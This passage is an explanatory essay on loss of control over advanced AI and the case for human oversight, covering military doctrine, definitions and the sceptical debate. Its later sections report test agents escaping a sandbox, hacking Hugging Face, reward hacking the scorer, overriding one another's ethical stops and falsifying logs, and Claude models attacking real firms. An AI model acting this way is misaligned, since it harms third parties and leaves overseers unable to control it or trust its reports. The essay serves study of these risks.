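# Loss of control over advanced AI as a reason for human oversight in military and civilian use

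## What do loss of control and human oversight mean?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence occurs when an AI system acts outside what the people responsible for it intend, and those people cannot promptly correct or stop it. Human oversight means the arrangements that guard against this, in which people monitor a system, understand enough of what it does, and can correct or stop it. A common argument in AI regulation, defence policy and arms-control talks is that advanced AI may act in ways nobody intended or understands, so people must keep the ability to oversee it, stop it and answer for it.

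People have worried about losing control of machines since the early days of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised the concern. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

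### Frontier models and AI agents

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing code and analysing images, whereas older software did one. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time. Developers build a model by running a very large network of simple calculating units over large amounts of data, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units to improve the output. The model's behaviour comes from this process rather than from rules written by the developers. They choose the data and the measure of success, but they cannot fully predict what the model will learn.

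Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned to go to the spot instead of the coin, even though the reward was sound. Reward hacking is a different fault, in which a system scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, because the score did not accurately measure what they wanted.

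An AI agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal, taking many steps without a person directing each one. While a chatbot answers and waits, an agent asked to repair a program opens files, runs commands, reads the error messages and tries again. An agent's autonomy depends partly on its abilities and partly on the permissions people give it. A programmer can approve every command, approve only those that change something, or let the agent work overnight and read the result in the morning. Each time people loosen these permissions, they lose a chance to see an action before it takes effect. They have a strong incentive to loosen them, because approving every step uses up much of the time that delegation was supposed to save. According to measurements in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the length of task that agents can handle alone has doubled about every seven months since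 2019.

Military writers describe the same progression. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, divide it into five levels. Assistive software gathers data and makes recommendations, and a person decides. Advisory software ranks the options. Under supervisory autonomy, the system carries out limited tasks while a person watches. Under conditional autonomy, it selects and executes actions within a set of missions that people authorised beforehand. At the top level, it adapts across complex environments, and people influence it only through strategy, design and doctrine. As autonomy increases, people exercise their judgement further ahead of the moment of action. This shift has begun by the advisory level, because the software has already narrowed the options before the officer sees them. Annett and Giordano argue that risk rises when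 people's engagement weakens, and that more autonomy does not by itself cause this.

### Three senses of "loss of control"

People use "loss of control" to mean at least three different things. In a *departure*, a system does something its operator did not intend. *Losing track* means people cannot follow what the system does, or cannot keep up with it. In an *irrecoverable loss*, nobody can regain control of the system.

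An AI system can depart from its developers' intentions without the developers losing track of it or losing control irrecoverably. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes a customer chatbot trained to earn high satisfaction scores. It learns to agree with everybody, which pleases users but leaves their dangerous misconceptions uncorrected. This is a departure, because the developers wanted the chatbot to help users rather than flatter them. Whether they have also lost track depends on what they monitor. If staff look only at the scores, they will mistake the fault for success, and it may continue for months. There is no prospect of an irrecoverable loss, because the company can withdraw the chatbot in an afternoon.

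The military case is less clear-cut. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The report was wrong because an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's account and its four anonymous sources. Military aircraft were already in the air when the error was discovered, writes Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*.

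Outsiders cannot tell whether there was a departure, because the public account does not say how the analyst used the software. The software may have invented the finding, or the analyst may have misread a sound one. What followed was clearly a case of losing track, as a false claim passed from one desk to an operation under way, with people involved at every stage. But the commanders never lost the power to call the operation off, and the boarding did not take place.

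Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. This is a reasonable guess, but the same gap in the public account means it can't be confirmed. People can also lose track of what a system is doing because it works too quickly. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may be too fast for the people who are supposed to verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

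The two most useful recent definitions differ in what they count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It explicitly distinguishes these cases from the ordinary misbehaviour of today's systems. It also separates *active* loss of control, in which a system undermines the controls on it, from *passive* loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. Its chapter on the subject deals with the active kind, which requires a system to have the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

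Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted outcomes. Because the definition refers only to "the human operator", a company that cannot stop its own agent has lost control even if the firm that owns the servers could still switch them off. The loss does not have to be permanent. They also provide a warning scale from 0 to 5, on which level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research settings, level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 4 includes widespread incidents with measurable harm. Only level 5, where corrective measures fail and harm occurs at scale, describes an actual loss of control. It is stricter than the definition, which does not mention scale.

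Some legislators would define loss of control much more broadly. A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 includes, in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' summary, a system that behaves contrary to instructions, operates beyond its intended scope or pursues goals its designers did not intend. The flattering chatbot would probably meet this definition, but it would fall far short of the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A tally of "loss-of-control incidents" therefore means little unless one knows the definition behind it. A broad definition causes alarm over ordinary faults, while a narrow one applies only once it is too late to act.

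### Oversight and the loop

Human oversight has three parts. The overseer must understand what the system is doing well enough to notice when it goes wrong. The overseer must also be able to intervene, which requires time and authority as well as a working off-switch. Finally, some identifiable person must be accountable for the result. Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, an engineer may see what is going wrong but have no means of stopping it. A responsibility gap occurs when accountability fails because no person controlled or could foresee the machine's act, so nobody can fairly answer for the harm.

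The commonest shorthand for the human role is the "loop". Human Rights Watch (2012), in a study of robotic weapons with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, gave the standard version:

- **In the loop:** a person must approve each action. The weapon can select a target but fires only on a human command.
- **On the loop:** the weapon selects and fires while a person watches and can veto.
- **Out of the loop:** no person is involved at the time of action.

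The terms also apply to civilian uses. A loan officer who approves each decision that software proposes is in the loop, a technician who watches a driverless taxi and can stop it is on the loop, and a spam filter runs with people out of the loop.

Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position, but not what that person knows or how long they have to decide. The operator of Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, is in the loop because they must give the command to fire, but they have to decide almost instantly for the interceptor to be of any use. Human Rights Watch recognised this problem in its own scheme and classed some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to count. A person can even be in the loop and control nothing of importance. In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons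 (CCW)* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 imagines a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information.

### "Meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment"

That complaint lies behind the best-known phrase in the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". But a doctrine note from his own department described an unmanned aircraft that fires based on data from its own sensors, without consulting a human, and said this could be legal if the controlling system properly weighed the legal principles.

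Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) argued that the minister's promise did not settle the matter, since somebody always sets some parameters for a mission and could therefore claim to be in control. The group called instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which required three things: adequate *information* about the target, the context and the weapon's effects; a positive *action* by a person to start the attack; and *accountability* for the outcome. These correspond closely to the three parts of oversight, except that "action" is stricter than an ability to intervene, because merely being able to halt an attack that the machine began would not satisfy it. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the group with coining the term "meaningful human control".

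Three years later, Article 36 (2016) based the reasoning on two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without knowing what is happening, does not provide that control. The word "meaningful" marks the threshold that control must meet. The group conceded that the word was open to interpretation, and intended it to make states work out what control it required.

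The words "individual attacks" matter more. International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to distinguish civilians from lawful targets and to avoid disproportionate harm. If a weapon is allowed to roam a wide area for days and its users count the whole operation as one attack, a single judgement at the start has to cover events nobody could foresee. Article 36 therefore argued that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer duration always mean less control.

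The US Defense Department had used different wording five months before the April paper. Its directive of 21 November 2012 calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2013) read the directive as requiring, for the time being, a human in the loop for lethal decisions unless senior officials waive the rule. The phrase itself doesn't specify where in the loop a human must be. A commander can exercise *judgment* by choosing the weapon, area and time and then letting the weapon run, whereas *control* suggests some continuing hold over it after launch. "Appropriate" also varies with the situation, which is why Article 36 preferred a more general word. The American wording fits a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile, but it lets the military using a weapon judge how much human involvement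 is enough. "Meaningful" gives outsiders a standard they can cite when they disagree with that judgment, though they can measure little against it until states agree on what it requires.

### A gun with software and a model on the staff

Military AI includes different kinds of systems, though public debate often treats it as one thing. The Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles. Its software is narrow. The crew know what sort of object triggers the gun, and they choose where and for how long it is active. According to Article 36, governments rely on this combination of knowledge and control when they defend such weapons as lawful. A mistake by the gun can kill within seconds, but the gun cannot draft an order or copy itself to another computer, and irrecoverable loss of control, as the *International AI Safety Report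 2026* defines it, does not apply to it.

Officers on a command staff might use a general-purpose model to summarise intercepts or draft an assessment. The model doesn't fire weapons itself, so its errors can affect their use only if people believe them. Those errors can concern any subject, which makes them hard to test for in advance. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have never questioned where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing far less of what it is based on.

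Many systems in the news belong to neither type. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends actions, such as targets, to a person who decides. Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify Hamas targets, had a narrow purpose like the Phalanx but acted only through people, as the model on the staff does. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it, because a person formally makes every decision. The categories begin to merge when a military gives a frontier agent access to weapons or to the networks that direct them, because the agent's permissions then matter as much as the weapon's sensors.

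## Why would a risk of losing control call for human oversight?

People usually make this argument in a sentence or two, which hides how many separate claims it contains. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Capable AI systems that have goals, and the power to act on them, may do things nobody intended.
2. Developers cannot yet rule this out by testing or inspecting a system beforehand.
3. Some of the resulting harms are grave or irreversible.
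4. A person who understands what the system is doing and can intervene makes those harms less likely or smaller.
5. That gain is worth its cost in speed and labour.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a danger, while 4 and 5 concern a remedy. Someone can accept the danger and still doubt the remedy.

None of the five requires believing that AI could end civilisation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines a much more ambitious argument. It holds that by 2070 people will be able to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, and will have strong incentives to do so. It also holds that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. On this argument, some of the unsafe systems will seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, and this will grow until nearly all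 of humanity has permanently lost power, which would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of all this at about 5 per cent in 2021, and at more than 10 per cent a year later. The case for oversight requires much less harm than this, and premise 3 would have been satisfied if American forces had boarded the Chinese ship because of a false report.

### How a system comes to do what nobody intended

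The oldest explanation is that people give the machine the wrong goal. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a factory owner who programs a plant to make as many bottles as possible and goes bankrupt with bottles nobody will buy before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The plant worked perfectly, but the owner had left out something too obvious to mention. Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to interfere, they must make certain beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire".

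Wiener applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. A machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring rules of those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that earned a winning score but sacrificed national survival.

Carlsmith reserves "misaligned" for behaviour that comes from a fault in a system's objectives. In Carlsmith's example, a trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has behaved in an unintended way, but its goal was not at fault. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a poor presentation. Greater ability tends to fix the trading system's problem, but it makes a system with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing that goal. Premise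 1 covers both kinds of fault, so it can be true even if misalignment turns out to be rare.

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the measure of success is sound. Training rewards behaviour on a limited set of examples, and several goals may produce the same behaviour on all of them, as "reach the coin" and "reach that spot" did for the coin-collecting agent. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes a system whose objectives would never make it misbehave on any physically possible input from one that does not misbehave on the inputs it will actually receive. The second standard is easier to meet, but only if the developers can predict or restrict those inputs. A warehouse operator can do much of this by fencing off the robots, but an army cannot, because its enemy is looking for situations that nobody tested.

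The third mechanism involves subgoals. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, following earlier work by Steve Omohundro, argued that very different final goals lead to similar subgoals. Carlsmith lists five: continuing to exist, keeping one's objectives unchanged, improving one's cognitive abilities, developing technology and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the first as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Even without a fear of death, a robot would avoid its off-switch if it had a goal and a model of the world good enough to predict that being switched off would prevent it from achieving that goal.

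Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned strategies that depended on controlling the blocks and ramps in their environment, although nobody rewarded them for touching these objects. Carlsmith concedes that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much the agents planned. The argument also applies "by default" only to systems that plan and understand how power would help them. A gun like the Phalanx does neither, so the argument gives no reason to worry about it.

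Where the mechanism applies, it affects oversight directly, because the overseer could interrupt the system. Wiener compared the difficulty to that of a slave owner, who wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient. He wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

Finally, many systems can together produce a result that none of their owners intended. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within the hour. Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed, and regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite this as a success for regulation in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The curbs worked partly because one authority could impose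 a halt on everybody, whereas no authority could impose one on two hostile armies whose automated systems were reacting to each other.

### What the other premises need

Premise 2 would be false if tests could cover the conditions a system will meet, or if engineers could predict its behaviour from its internal workings. Narayanan and Kapoor, though sceptical of catastrophe, give an example of how testing can fail. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

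That was an ordinary design error, and better auditing could have caught it. The problem is harder if a system can recognise a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as one precondition for Carlsmith's argument that some systems will be aware of whether they are in training or deployment. Good behaviour in testing would then be weak evidence of good behaviour in deployment. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* (2025), from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, points out that this would undermine military plans for responsible AI, which rely heavily on proper testing. The premise is weakest for narrow systems, military or civilian, because engineers can list most of what such a system will encounter.

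Premise 3 is easier to establish in war because nobody can reverse a death or easily call back a retaliatory strike, whereas a company can refund a wrong charge and a court can restore a benefit that software wrongly stopped. Civilian harm can still be grave if one system operates in many places at once. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a misbehaving agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, although they blame the concentration of power more than the AI. Carlsmith adds that some harm might be unusually hard to reverse because an AI system could try to defeat the people containing the damage. Nuclear contamination also spreads and is difficult to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist them.

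For premise 4 to hold, the overseer needs information as well as a way to stop the machine. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they no longer sense their body's position. The operator can stop the machine but doesn't know when to. Wiener thought people could probably understand any machine eventually, but perhaps not until long after it had finished its task. The draughts-playing programs of the time could already beat the person who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

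The overseer's judgement must also be better than the machine's when they disagree, since a person who stops a correct action does harm too. Oversight must also be practical in daily use. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, if a person has to approve every action, either the approvals become a formality or a less safe competitor wins. They consider this an extreme form of oversight and prefer to combine others: audits before and during use, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks abnormal, minimal access to data and tools, and designs that make actions reversible. In a nuclear reactor, narrow automatic systems handle whatever needs superhuman speed, and people keep overall control.

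Premise 5 depends on who bears the cost. In civilian life, a regulator can impose the same cost on every competitor, and carelessness can itself be expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor cite driverless cars, where the cautious Waymo came to lead the industry while Cruise, which expanded more aggressively, had its licence revoked and fell behind. They attribute much of this difference to the companies' safety records. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a handful of companies in an industry where crashes are easy to see and to blame on someone.

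No regulator can make rival armies bear the same burden of oversight. Kritski and Almeida (2026) write in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that Washington and Beijing both recognise the risks of advanced AI but worry that their own restraint would help the other. Project Ploughshares describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project intended to let commanders make critical decisions at "machine speed". Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, one of the contractors, predicted that forces with AI agents would go from first strike to decisive victory before weaker opponents understood what was happening. Wang had a commercial interest in this prediction, but a commander who even partly believes it will see every minute of human review as a danger. The conflict between the need for oversight and the pressure to avoid it is therefore greatest in war, where the harms are worse and the inputs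 less predictable than in most civilian uses, but rivalry makes oversight a greater disadvantage.

### If the overseer cannot keep up

If premises 1 to 3 are true but premise 4 is false because the system is too fast or too complex for anyone to supervise, the danger is not a reason to appoint an overseer. It could still be a reason to restrict what the system may do, to keep it out of certain roles, or not to build it.

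The writers who developed the theory of loss of control mostly hoped to prevent it by giving machines the right goals, rather than by relying on an overseer. Wiener wanted people to get the machine's purpose right in advance. In a 2015 talk that Carlsmith quotes, Bostrom said we should not be confident of keeping "a superintelligent genie locked up in its bottle forever", and concluded that it must share our values. In 2019, Russell proposed building systems that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are, and that treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Such a system would have a reason to let itself be switched off, because a person reaching for the switch probably knows that something is wrong. This would make oversight easier, but engineers would have to build it into the machine.

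One way to rescue premise 4 is to apply oversight to earlier decisions. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies the ideas of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI, treats loss of control as an unfolding process rather than a single moment, and advises analysts to "think up the chain" from the failure. An operator may have two seconds to react, while the people who chose the system's permissions had months. But earlier decisions depend more on foresight, and if premise 2 is right, nobody can reliably predict the system's behaviour. Early oversight therefore works best when it doesn't depend on prediction. For example, a team can deny an agent access to the payments system without knowing what the agent would have done with it.

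Limits on deployment follow fairly directly from the failure of premise 4. If nobody can supervise a system in a certain role, and its failures there would be grave, people should keep it out of that role unless they have another adequate safeguard. Limits on development are justified only if building and testing the system is itself dangerous, or if people are likely to deploy it whatever the rules say. Carlsmith's premise about strong incentives supports the concern about deployment. Evidence that testing can be dangerous came in 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) connects such incidents with growing calls to slow AI development, including a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,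 to "pace the frontier".

Limits on advanced AI can also cause harm. *AI as Normal Technology* opposes confining it to a few trusted organisations, because doing so concentrates power and makes society less resilient when something goes wrong. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) rejects that essay's view of the technology, but it also opposes slowing down work on at least defensive capabilities while adversaries accelerate their offensive ones. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether limits would reduce it.

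### Would a perfectly reliable machine need an overseer?

Loss of control is only one reason for wanting a person involved. Campaigners and diplomats also appeal to human dignity, the law of war and accountability, often in the same speech. The argument from loss of control can be separated from these other grounds because it would not apply to a machine that always did exactly what its operators intended. For such a machine, premise 1 would be false.

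The argument from dignity would apply even to a perfect machine. It holds that a human life should not end through a process in which nobody grasped what was at stake, however accurate that process is. Article 36's appeal to what most people find unacceptable doesn't depend on accuracy either. Critics can reply that someone killed by a distant operator's missile is hardly treated with more dignity, and that insisting on a human decision would mean more civilian deaths if the perfect machine killed fewer civilians. The dignity argument also applies less widely in civilian use. It has some force when software decides a prison sentence, but very little when software balances an electricity grid.

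The legal case for human oversight depends partly on how international humanitarian law is interpreted. If the law requires only certain results, a machine that always spared civilians as the rules require would satisfy it. If the people who plan or decide on an attack must make the required judgements themselves, a person is still needed, although a commander might make those judgements before launch. Proportionality is a further problem because it requires someone to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. There is no agreed scale for doing so, which makes it unclear what a "perfectly reliable" answer would be.

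A machine that did only what its operators intended would close the responsibility gap, provided that records showed who gave the order. But perfect obedience is also dangerous because, as Carlsmith notes, designers' intentions may not be good. A perfectly obedient machine would fire on a crowd if ordered to, whereas a soldier can refuse. This is a reason to put checks on the person giving orders, which an overseer loyal to that person would not provide.

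Because of these differences, a manufacturer can answer the argument from loss of control, but not the argument from dignity, with evidence that its system has become more reliable. The two arguments may also call for different kinds of overseer. To prevent accidents, a military might want a technician who watches for abnormal behaviour and rarely interferes. To respect dignity, it would need someone who considers each target, even if that person sometimes made the result worse.

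### The sceptical case

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems will misbehave and that people should control them. But they dispute that this misbehavior is likely to end in catastrophe, and that preventing catastrophe requires drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. In their account, growing capability leads to loss of control only if AI systems also acquire growing power. People worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) assume that this growth in power is hard to prevent, so they try to make powerful systems benevolent, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent systems from acquiring the power.

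Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to remove dangerous systems early. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. They respond by imagining a robot that is sent to the shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible" and breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners, they argue, would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave a similar system control of anything important. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter.

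*AI as Normal Technology* explicitly excludes military AI, so its reassurances about gradual adoption, regulation and market discipline do not extend to armed forces.

The main reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The paper argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, however cautious hospitals are, and that the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and militaries. The group agrees that external controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, because they gain time. It expects these controls to fail against much more capable systems, as good passwords fail against a determined intelligence service. Even with excellent computer security, spy agencies still need to know whether their own staff are working for the enemy.

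The group also rejects the idea of a separate class of speculative risks. Skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war have differed by a factor of ten, yet Narayanan and Kapoor treat that risk as non-speculative. The early weeks of Covid-19 showed that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to ignore it. Kritski and Almeida draw a similar conclusion from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people threatened by their own technology should let the anticipation of danger guide them. However, they fear what people will do with military AI, and dismiss the idea of machines deciding to exterminate humanity as a fantasy.

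The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument about how to define speculative risk. Its case against external controls is less certain because it depends on a forecast that AI will soon improve itself far beyond human ability, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

The sceptics have since partly changed their view in response to events. In September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not "even seem particularly hard". A year later, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that control is not a solved problem and needs serious investment. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. The first admission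 weakens the paperclip argument. That argument assumed that a dangerous system would fail its early tests harmlessly, but the agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

They have kept the core of their position. They argue that known techniques would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that companies would do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also see the incidents as evidence that trouble will arrive gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. Many AI safety researchers draw the opposite lesson, because they expect agents to learn to conceal their reasoning as they become more capable.

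## What evidence shows AI systems acting beyond human intention?

In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. The agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's test systems to get online and communicate with one another, and then broke into Hugging Face.

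OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack.

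According to *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which had failed. The agents still gained administrative access to live systems and reached some source code. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to this test or a similar one, and Hugging Face found no changes to the models it offers the public. The agents then gained administrative access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network before OpenAI noticed on 19 July.

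OpenAI had left off some protections used in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It also did not run the monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate the monitors' effectiveness, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. In a separate test, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

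### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were trying to pass the test. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had correctly answered any of 198 tasks in the test, and some tasks had no legitimate solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within four hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read a published paper about ExploitGym and assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They then spent much of their effort making the cheating look legitimate, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The break-in did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check.

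This was reward hacking, and training had probably encouraged it. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one training run, and that the training then reinforced it. That run contributed to the unreleased model behind most of the attack. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), gives a similar explanation. He says that a scoring program that misses the cheating still rewards it, and "such cheats become more likely next time".

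The agents' reasoning shows that they knew they had left the test. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the group's research, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

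One agent stopped, giving the reason "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, though no person had authorised anything. A few agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added "We won't."

The investigators also found that agents had falsified records of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the examples they saw were small trials, though more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were usually trying to fool the scorer. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but a false record misleads a human overseer regardless of whom the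 agent meant to fool.

The investigation was limited to six days at OpenAI and seven agreed questions, and it concentrated on one week in July. The researchers could not run the main model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though agents using that model accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity under investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers say that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. These limits barely weaken the findings about what the agents did, which rest on thousands of messages. They matter more for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because an unreliable model can easily miss examples when searching transcripts.

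The agents clearly acted outside what OpenAI intended, and the company lost track of them, but it did not lose control permanently. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI later stopped the tests and locked the main model away.

### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, in six of which Claude entered the systems of real organisations. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing contractor had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to escape from anything.

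The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different model. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It attacked the company in four runs and eventually recognised in each that the system was real. In two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. The target being real did not lead it to stop in any of the four.

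Claude Mythos 5 published booby-trapped software on a public site, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The third model, which was unreleased, broke into a company's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

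Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. The first search had missed it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases.

Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. This partly fits the Mythos 5 case, because the model acted on a false belief, much as Carlsmith's trading system misjudged a share price. But Mythos 5 had reasoned its way to that belief despite good evidence against it. By September, Anthropic was most worried about the model's recklessness, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic's description fits Opus 4.7 badly, because that model identified a real company and kept attacking it.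 The newest of the three models behaved best, which is encouraging, though Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

All four cases were departures from human intention. Anthropic had also lost track of what its models were doing, since it did not discover the January break-in until August. The two victims it had contacted by the end of July had not noticed anything either. But Anthropic could still stop its models whenever it chose, and it suspended all its cybersecurity tests the day its review found the first signs of trouble.

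### OpenAI's list

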